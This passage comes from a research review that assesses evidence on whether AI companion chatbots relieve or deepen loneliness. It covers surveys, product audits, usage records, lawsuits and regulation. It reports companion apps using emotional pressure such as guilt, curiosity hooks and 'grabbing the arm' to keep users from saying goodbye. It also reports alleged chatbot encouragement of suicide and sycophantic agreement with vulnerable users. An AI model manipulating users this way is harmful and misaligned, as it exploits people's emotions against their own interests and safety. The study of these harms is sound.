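The five profiles that Sahandi and Banks found among people who talk to AI socially allow a closer comparison between how people said AI affected their sense of connection and how lonely they were. For relatedness, people rated how talking to the AI had affected feelings such as "how close and connected you feel with others". The loneliness questions did not mention AI and covered how often in the past two weeks people had lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

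| Profile | Share of users | Relatedness through the AI | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The profiles accounted for 34% of the variance in relatedness, meaning how much closeness users get from the AI, but only 4% of the variance in loneliness. For example, in the two largest groups, the intimate-casual users scored two points higher on relatedness than the disengaged-utilitarian users but were equally lonely.

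A pseudo-satisfier of affection would produce this gap, because its users would feel cared for but be no less lonely. But the gap has other explanations besides the possibility that lonelier people form stronger bonds and then benefit from them. Sahandi and Banks built the profiles partly from questions about closeness to the AI, so the profiles were bound to predict relatedness through the AI fairly well. Loneliness also has many causes, including bereavement, illness and moving to a new city, and closeness to any one friend might not account for much more than 4% of it either.

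The top row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea of pseudo-satisfaction. The most bonded users were the least lonely. They scored 1.4 points lower on a seven-point loneliness scale than the people who treated the AI most like an object, which is a large difference. These bonded users may simply have found company that works for them.

There were also only about 30 of them, and their loneliness did not differ significantly from that of the two middling groups, which scored about 3.4. They gave nearly the highest possible answers to almost everything, including how useful and productive the AI was, so some may tend to answer surveys positively. Others may have counted the AI as a companion when the survey asked whether they lacked companionship. Sahandi and Banks note that their loneliness questions did not distinguish between feeling disconnected from people and feeling disconnected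 from the AI. A follow-up survey could ask about each separately to show whether the bonded users also have people in their lives.

### Character.AI users, once and a year later

Character.AI is an app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other personas, many of them made by other users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 of its American users. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

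People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using the app. They were also more willing to confide in chatbots, but they did not use the app more intensively overall. People who came mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than those who came for other reasons, and the gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot. In general, however, people who used the app more intensively scored higher on well-being.

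Stanford HAI's press summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than these findings by suggesting that the chatbots do more harm to people with few friends. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people with small networks, as earlier research had, but no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made that link stronger or weaker. Their survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show that anything got worse.

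The team then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). They measured engagement in three ways: intensity, which combines time spent using the chatbots and how much they had become part of daily life; use for companionship; and self-disclosure. Well-being was the average of six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

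Of the 439 participants, 331 were still using chatbots. Use persisted far more than in the trials, where most people dropped the chatbot once the researchers stopped asking them to use it. This is partly because participants had to have used Character.AI for over a month before they were recruited. Among the 331, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

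People who were intensive users at the start tended to be intensive users a year later (0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). Intensive use at follow-up went with slightly lower well-being (−0.08), after adjusting for well-being at the start. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of early use through continued use:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Someone one standard deviation above average in early intensity would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later because they had kept up their use. The equivalent figure was −0.02 for self-disclosure and for companionship as users described it in their own words. For companionship as users' stated main purpose, it was −0.01 and could have been due to chance.

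Zhang and colleagues also tested displacement by asking people at follow-up how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week.

| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time spent with people | Link between that time and well-being | Effect through time with people | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, in users' own words | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
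| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. By a rough calculation from the published figures, 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.03 points on the seven-point well-being scale.

The path through time with people makes up only about 30% of the total link between engagement and well-being in each row, so the results don't support the claim in the abstract of *Living with AI Companions* that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link. Zhang and colleagues probably chose "mainly" because the remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but at −0.06 it is still more than twice as large as the path through time with people (−0.02). Among people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and was significant.

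### Why the panel cannot establish displacement

Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so the data also can't show which changed first. As with the heavy users in the four-week ChatGPT trial, a setback partway through could explain all three. For example, a user whose best friend moved away after eight months would fit every figure in the table, even though the chatbot hadn't displaced anyone.

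Displacement also means that time with people falls, but the researchers did not ask about that time in the first survey. Someone who saw few people in both 2024 and 2025 would therefore count towards the finding. To check the timing, the researchers simulated chatbot use between the two surveys by mixing the first and second measurements in different proportions. The link with well-being stayed negative in every mixture but weakened as they gave the first measurement more weight. Only the first measurement clearly came before the change in well-being, so the weakening is a reason to doubt that chatbot use came first.

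The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of 22 studies in which over 2,000 people carried devices that recorded parts of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the average number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. Pfeifer suspects that texting and messaging account for much of the decline. Companion chatbots like today's did not exist then, so some of their users may already have been talking less before they started using them.

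None of this makes displacement unlikely. In a randomized trial, researchers paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, and those users spent more time with others in person. The panel's result points in the same direction and comes from people who use chatbots for company, which most of the trial's participants did not do. It adds some support for displacement, though less than the paper's title suggests.

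### Loneliness and chatbot use over four surveys

More frequent surveys give a better idea of the order of events. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four times. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, whether for regular chats, companionship or advice on life decisions.

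Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed:

| Measure of loneliness | Does it predict more chatbot use later? | Does chatbot use predict more of it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | yes | yes |
| Low social connection (a broader scale) | yes | no significant link |

On both measures, lonelier people turn to chatbots, but the evidence suggesting that chatbots then make them lonelier comes only from the single question. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months with a chatbot shouldn't be expected to change much. This is plausible, but chance also often produces a result on one measure and not the other, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

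They also asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup. Participants had lower social connection after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more after breakups or any of the other events. This makes it less likely that a major event caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, though it doesn't rule out smaller troubles, such as a fading friendship.

The pattern for emotional isolation resembles the two processes on Facebook, except that here the isolation seems to grow. If loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness, people should use chatbots more and more. But the average frequency of social use hardly changed over the year. The loop may be weak, or it may affect too few people to move the average. Some people may also try a chatbot, find it doesn't help and give it up.

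Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. The comparison fits a small singular satisfier better than a pseudo-satisfier, because potato chips do contain calories. Dunn worries about people who let the chips replace meals. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

### Older and more isolated users

Two surveys suggest that more isolated people may do better with chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was greater among people with fewer human ties. Among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large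 survey of Japanese adults in which the link between AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest.

These findings are about people like the 78-year-old widower, whom the trials mostly left out, and they suggest the opposite of the Character.AI results. But neither finding supports more than a guess that he would benefit. The Guangzhou researchers questioned volunteers only once. An older person who has learned to use a chatbot for company may be healthier, better educated or closer to a helpful grandchild than one who hasn't, and could be less lonely for any of those reasons. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that what happens to 27-year-olds on Character.AI also happens to widowers.

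*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The same support may therefore comfort a shy student at first but make it harder to deal with people later.

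This is somewhat uncertain because the researchers used a simple model that mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. They had tried a model that separates the two, but it failed to produce a solution. In the simpler model, a student who is always anxious and always relies on a chatbot could look like evidence that one leads to the other.

### Use that people struggle to control

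Some people keep using AI when they would rather stop. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for early signs of this in 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. They define problematic use much as Meta did, and their questionnaire covers problems such as preoccupation with AI, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others.

At the end of the experiment, participants rated four motives for using AI: escaping problems, company, entertainment and getting things done. Each predicted problematic use a year later. People who expressed any wish for escape or company scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who expressed none. But when Suh and colleagues analyzed all four motives together, they could not tell which mattered most.

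What people used AI for accounted for much more of the link than how often they used it. Among people who had wanted company, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link and frequency for 22%. Among people who had just wanted to get things done, emotional use accounted for nearly all of it. Suh and colleagues take this as a warning about "drift" towards emotional use. By this account, a company that looked only at hours of use would miss most of the people at risk.

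However, emotional use and problematic use were bound to correlate to some extent because their definitions overlap. Emotional use meant using AI "to manage my feelings" or to overcome difficulties, and the problematic-use scale counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. Suh and colleagues also measured both only in the final survey, so they could not observe any drift.

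Serious problems were rare. Only 7 of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody averaged "somewhat agree" or higher. Being lonely in 2024 did not predict problematic use in 2025, but people with problematic use in 2025 were lonelier at that time. That would fit with the use coming before the loneliness, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest link between earlier loneliness and later problematic use.

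During the experiment, the researchers had asked some participants to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, these participants had no more problematic use than the others, so a few weeks of assigned conversations do not seem to create a lasting habit. The share of participants who reported a mental-health condition rose from 47% to 68% over the period, but the increase was unrelated to how much people used AI or how problematic their use was.

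The scale would also miss most false satisfaction. If the widower enjoyed his nightly hour but was no less lonely after a year, he would score close to the minimum.

### Dropouts, volunteers and self-reports

The people who stop answering surveys may be the ones researchers most need to hear from. In the Character.AI panel, 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. In Suh and colleagues' study, dropouts were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition.

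Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and including it in their models. This can account for differences measured at the start, but not for what happened to people afterwards. If the users who got into trouble stopped answering, the true link with well-being is more negative than −0.08. If those who left had made new friends and lost interest in both chatbots and surveys, the true link could be more or less negative, depending on what caused these changes.

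The panel does include 108 people who had quit chatbots, a group most studies of users lack. If Character.AI seriously harmed its users, those who quit should have been noticeably better off, and including them should have strengthened the link between use and low well-being. The link was weaker with them (−0.08) than without them (−0.12). Quitting may have brought little benefit, or some people may have quit because they were already unhappy.

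Self-selection causes problems even with a perfect response rate. Everyone in the panel had chosen Character.AI and stuck with it for at least a month, so people who tried it, disliked it and left are missing. The panel also had no comparison group of people who had never used a companion. It therefore allows comparisons between more and less intensive users, but doesn't show whether either group would have been better off without the app.

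Another weakness is that self-reports can be very inaccurate. In the earlier Character.AI survey, only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some people may be embarrassed to say they use a chatbot for company, but some of those conversations were probably fiction. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and someone who writes a love story with a chatbot may be meeting needs for leisure and creation rather than looking for affection.

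Mood also affects answers. On a bad day, a person may underestimate both how satisfied they are with life and how much time they spent with friends last week. That alone could produce a link as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found between time with people and well-being. Mood would be less likely to distort phone records or a daily diary. Asking about time with people in every survey would take almost no extra effort.

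The safest conclusion is that loneliness leads people to chatbots. This pattern appears on both of Folk and Dunn's measures and fits the findings on Character.AI users with few friends. Chatbots may then make people lonelier, and the surveys that follow Western users tend to point that way, but the links are so small that dropouts or bad moods could explain them. For affection, the evidence is consistent with chatbots being a mild pseudo-satisfier among people who use companions for months. It gives no good reason to call them violators, but there is little evidence about the heaviest users, who were the least likely to fill in the second questionnaire.

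## Product audits, usage records and reported harms

Researchers can avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys by testing products directly and analyzing records of real conversations. Sudden product changes and lawsuits provide weaker evidence, but about people whom trials and surveys rarely reach.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether six popular companion apps try to keep a user talking after the user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure.

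Five of the apps used it: PolyBuzz in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average for the five is 37.4%, which the paper's abstract applies to "1,200 real farewells". With Flourish included, the average is 31%, and GPT-4o sent the farewells to the apps.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, who may have been written as possessive. The audit also doesn't show that companies designed these replies. Chai, which has described training its chatbots to keep conversations going, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps.

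In records from Flourish, users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations. If that rate held for the other five apps, about 4% of their conversations would include a pressured farewell. The share would be higher for heavy users, since people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six responses. They could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

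| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

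By these averages, the promise of one more thing led users to send almost 16 times as many messages as a neutral farewell did (the abstract gives "up to 14×"). The multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a neutral farewell. The difference in time was 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of pressure. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. A pseudo-satisfier has to feel satisfying, so this extra time doesn't qualify as one. It is closer to the regretted time in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

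The most effective reply also had no detectable effect on people's intention to quit, so a company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would have little reason to remove it. The needy reply was the least effective, and guilt did not explain any of the extra use. This is mild evidence against De Freitas's later argument that apps keep people using them by appealing to their urge to give care. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the result may not apply to someone like the widower, who has used his for months.

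### Emotional use in ChatGPT's records

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used language models to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves. They concentrated on "power users" of voice mode, people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

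Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never showed any given cue of emotional use. In the top tenth, cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Because this sample consisted of very heavy voice users, it doesn't show how common emotional use was among the 400 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But because the cues were concentrated in a small group, a trial that reports averages, like Fang and colleagues' companion study, could miss serious effects on a few people.

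The team also followed power users for up to three months. Most of those with at least 14 days of use showed emotional cues at a steady or falling rate, so most heavy users evidently don't drift toward emotional use, at least within three months. A small group showed more cues over time, but the team can't tell from the logs whether the increase came from the chatbot or from something like a bereavement or a divorce.

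OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT's weekly users. The last column below applies them to 800 million people, slightly fewer than the weekly total in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
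| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures could also be far off, because a detector for something rare tends to produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are worryingly attached, and the software detects 80 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 180 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

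The attachment row is the most relevant to pseudo-satisfaction, since OpenAI looked for attachment that comes at the expense of people's relationships, obligations or well-being. Even if the true share were half the estimate, it would still amount to about 600,000 people a week. But a weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people appear each week, and without a comparison group it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse off.

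OpenAI also trained the model to encourage people who rely on it emotionally to spend time with others. It estimates that this update reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80%. The chatbot could become more synergic if users follow this encouragement, but OpenAI did not measure whether they spent more time with others.

### Long-term users and overreliance

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users who posted on Reddit. The researchers compared each user's posts from the year before they first mentioned using Replika with their posts from the year after, and with posts by similar people. Replika users came to write more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

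The university presents this as one of the first long-term causal studies of AI companions. The comparison is better evidence than a single survey, but in the team's 18 interviews, people often reported turning to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Those circumstances could account for the sadder posts, and matching people on their earlier posts can't fully correct for this. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that effortless support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people gradually stop reaching out. That resembles what Ibrahim and colleagues found after a single sycophantic conversation.

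In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114 transcripts of Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, after excluding those that consisted only of role-play. They looked for 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They separately looked for harms connected to the relationship with the chatbot.

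At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but the more alarming behaviors were rare. The most common behavior was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy", followed by sharing details of one's private life. Users said they did not need to talk to other people in only five transcripts, and only one transcript showed a user returning compulsively. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of all the messages that showed overreliance, much as a few power users accounted for a large share of emotional use in ChatGPT.

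Harm appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Some of it may have been existing unhappiness that the conversation revealed. One user told a chatbot that they had not realized how lonely they were until they began talking to it. Another felt worse when a chatbot recommended a therapist she could not afford. A third credited a chatbot with keeping her alive, but felt guilty for not making more time for it. In Max-Neef's terms, she may have found protection in the chatbot and also come to depend on it.

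The transcripts can't show how common any of this is, because the donors were volunteers. They also rarely show how a relationship develops. Half of the donors whose files had usable dates had histories covering less than about three hours.

### When a companion changes or disappears

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and its chatbots began answering sexual messages with "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version of their companions.

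*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day after the update. Much of this increase came from people posting more overall, since positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, while it had hardly changed around the same date a year earlier. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention services.

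In a separate survey of 120 Replika users, respondents expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favorite app, car or game character, but less than losing a pet. They did not expect to be more disappointed than if they lost the app or the car, so by "mourning" they probably meant more than disappointment. But the researchers recruited them in Replika's fan communities with help from its chief executive, and casual users might feel very differently.

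OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many also objected to having no choice, so part of the protest concerned freedom more than affection.

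OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, disputes that the newer ones lost empathy. If that is right, people may have missed a particular companion more than the quality of its support. According to De Freitas's review, Replika users showed stronger signs of loss than ChatGPT users did.

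Grief over losing a chatbot is good evidence that people felt attached to it, but not that it met their need for affection. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became sadder about losing their chatbot over a month in which it had no measurable benefit for their health. Grief also doesn't show that the attachment was an unhealthy dependence, since widows grieve after healthy marriages too.

Suppose the widower's chatbot shuts down. If it had been meeting his need, he should become lonelier and stay that way until he finds a replacement. If it had only made him dependent, he should be upset for a few weeks and then be no lonelier than he was while using it. He could also have a sharp early reaction followed by a smaller lasting loss, which would suggest that it had done both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure loneliness before the shutdown and for months afterward, which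 the studies of Replika and GPT-4o did not do. Until then, the best guess is that heavy users experience both effects, in proportions that vary from person to person.

How a relationship ends may also affect how much it hurts. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion communities, found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure, while those who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to undo it. Replika and OpenAI both reversed their decisions, which may have encouraged some users to keep trying.

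### Whether any product is a violator

If a person in crisis turned to a chatbot for safety and the chatbot contributed to their suicide, that use of it would be a violator, because death makes it impossible to meet the need for protection or any other need. It is difficult to determine whether the chatbot contributed.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, grew deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from offline life and experienced it as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. If the allegations are true, the chatbot first displaced other sources of affection and then failed to protect him. Character.AI initially argued that free-speech law covered its chatbots' output. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle this suit and several brought by other families, so no court has decided what caused Setzer's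 death.

OpenAI faces many lawsuits whose claims were unproven when filed. In June 2026, a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man sued, saying the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

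OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems did not always behave as intended in sensitive situations, and has worked to make safeguards more reliable in long conversations. It disputes that this makes it responsible for deaths. Responding to an earlier suit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, it denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

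Both sides' evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If roughly a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, some of them will die even if it has no effect on anyone, and their families may then find the conversations. Among so many people, a small increase in risk could cause many deaths without being obvious from any single case. Urging someone 100 times to seek help is a weak defense if other replies made matters worse.

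There is also evidence of benefit. De Freitas's review cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide, and Therabot reduced symptoms of depression in a randomized trial. The same review cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to serious mental health problems. Users' accounts of being saved are as uncertain as families' accounts of harm, but they make it hard to call emotional support from chatbots a violator in general. For some people, it may be a singular satisfier of the need for protection.

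The most plausible violator of human needs is a long conversation in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. Such a person needs protection, and the chatbot's agreement could make them less safe while also damaging their understanding and relationships. Researchers could test this when a company releases a safer model to some users before others. They would compare rates of self-harm in the two groups, using health records that users consent to link.

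Violators are also imposed on people, but these users chose to open ChatGPT. Someone who can't afford a therapist has not made that choice entirely freely, but the term "violator" would fit better if a health service replaced its crisis counselors with a chatbot that gave dangerous advice.

Plaintiffs have got further against social media companies. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that campaigners also celebrated a New Mexico verdict from the day before. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, according to 1290 WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). In June, the judge rejected the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google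 Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July.

This verdict is stronger evidence than an allegation or a settlement, because jurors heard both sides and held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. But it concerns one person, and the jurors did not have to decide which need she was trying to meet or whether she could still meet it. The services could have been inhibiting satisfiers that kept her in touch with friends but did too much harm to her health. In experiments that took Facebook and Instagram away from adults, the effects were far too small to justify calling the platforms violators in ordinary use.

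### How the law has responded

Lawmakers have mostly focused on protection. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal talk and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal talk. Companies must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors, and must remind them every three hours to take a break. The California law also lets people sue if a violation harms them. Reminders that a companion is not a person may do little for the many users who already know it is software.

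China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to addressing pseudo-satisfaction. According to *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the rules prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence, ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require companies to give notice before closing a service and to let users copy their data. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Before the Chinese rules took effect, several companies withdrew or restricted companions that users had created, while others changed theirs but kept them running. Yuan and colleagues found that people who saved their conversations and moved to another service did not always recover the old companion's shared memories or familiar manner. Rules against dependence can therefore hurt people who are already dependent, so regulators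 should require companies to give them time and help to leave.

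## What users say and how communities apply the matrix

Max-Neef wanted the people who live with a satisfier to decide together which kind it is, and he and his colleagues developed a workshop to help them do so. A few researchers have since applied his categories to life online. Many more have simply asked chatbot users what they get from chatbots.

### How a group fills in the matrix

Max-Neef and colleagues explain the method through an imaginary two-day workshop for fifty people. On the first day, participants split into five groups of ten, and each group gets 36 blank sheets, one for each cell of the matrix. They write down whatever stops people in their society from meeting each need, and spend two hours on each column. For participation, they might put "indifference" under Being and "discriminate" under Doing. That evening, volunteers merge the five matrices into one by removing repetitions.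 The next day, participants form nine new groups, one for each need, and each group agrees on the most damaging entry in each of its four cells.

If there is time, everyone repeats the exercise for the society they would like to live in. The negative matrix stays out of sight so that they don't just write down its opposites. Then they compare the two matrices and look for satisfiers that could lead from the negative one to the desired one. They discuss whether the community could produce each proposed satisfier itself, and whether it would help with one need or several.

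In early 1987, fifty senior university officials and academics did this exercise in Bogotá. Their final list included aggressiveness, censorship, apathy, dependence and repressive institutions. The list suggested that Colombia's deeper problem was fear, although most people would have said it was violence, and that measures aimed only at violence might address the wrong problem. The exercise couldn't show whether the fear caused the violence or the other way round.

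In a British workshop, about forty business people and activists listed things they suspected of damaging affection, including turning it into a commodity, the commercialization of caring, automation and computerization. Companion apps were still decades away, but a similar group today would probably have a lot to say about them.

Max-Neef relies on testimony because he thinks the way people experience their needs, and so the quality of their lives, "is, ultimately, subjective". He also argues that nobody can impose this kind of development by law or decree. He counts the method itself as synergic because people who analyze their own situation are already participating and learning, which they would not be doing if experts wrote the same list for them.

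Users' testimony can't be used to detect a false sense that a need has been met. Suppose two widowers both say that a chatbot has made them less lonely, but only one of them is less lonely during the rest of the week. Both are sincere, so a facilitator will get the same answer even after longer or gentler questioning. Other people in the room may help, since a neighbor might have noticed that one of the men no longer comes to play cards. But discussion can also strengthen a mistake that everyone shares, as it often does with stereotypes.

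Users are better at reporting what they used to do with the time they spent on an app, whom they might have called instead, and why they stopped using it than at judging whether it had any lasting effect. Their answers are evidence about displacement and demand, but they can't settle whether the effect lasted.

The full workshop is also slow. *How to?!* (Spiering and Barrera, 2020), a guide for facilitators, mentions complaints about its length and complexity and describes shortcuts, such as filling in the matrix from documents, expert opinion or questionnaires. These save time but leave out the kind of discussion that moved the Bogotá group from talking about violence to talking about fear. Workshops are also harder to use for companion chatbots, because very isolated people are unlikely to attend for two days, and a man with an AI girlfriend may not want to mention her in front of his neighbors.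 Private interviews are probably a better way to reach both.

### Two studies of life online

In *The use of digital environments for the satisfaction of fundamental human needs*, Valerio-Ureña (2024) applied the typology to adolescents in Santa Fe de la Laguna, an Indigenous Purépecha community in Michoacán, Mexico. The study was quasi-ethnographic, borrowing anthropologists' methods for studying a community from within. Digital environments met the needs for affection, leisure and identity most. Some of the adolescents' online actions were singular or even synergic satisfiers, but many were pseudo-satisfiers, inhibiting satisfiers or "potentially destructive" ones.

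The study classified actions rather than apps, as the theory requires. It also found that the effects depended mainly on the adolescents' digital literacy, their emotional well-being and whether their parents actively guided them. If so, the same video app could be synergic for one adolescent and a pseudo-satisfier for another. But a study of a single community can't show how common each kind is elsewhere, and the word "potentially" suggests a risk of destruction rather than observed destruction. Observing what adolescents do online also doesn't show how well their needs would have been met without it.

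Quintana and Valbuena (2014), in *Cibercomunicación*, stayed closer to Max-Neef's own procedure. They worked with communication students in Soacha, a city next to Bogotá, who belonged to a research group on social networks. The data date from about 2010 and 2011. The students gave interviews, held discussions both in person and in a Facebook group, and told stories about how they had met their needs online and offline. The researchers then compared these stories with the matrix. The students' judgments of Facebook came out as follows:

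| Kind | Needs |
|---|---|
| Violator | no strong examples |
| Pseudo-satisfier | identity, understanding, affection, participation |
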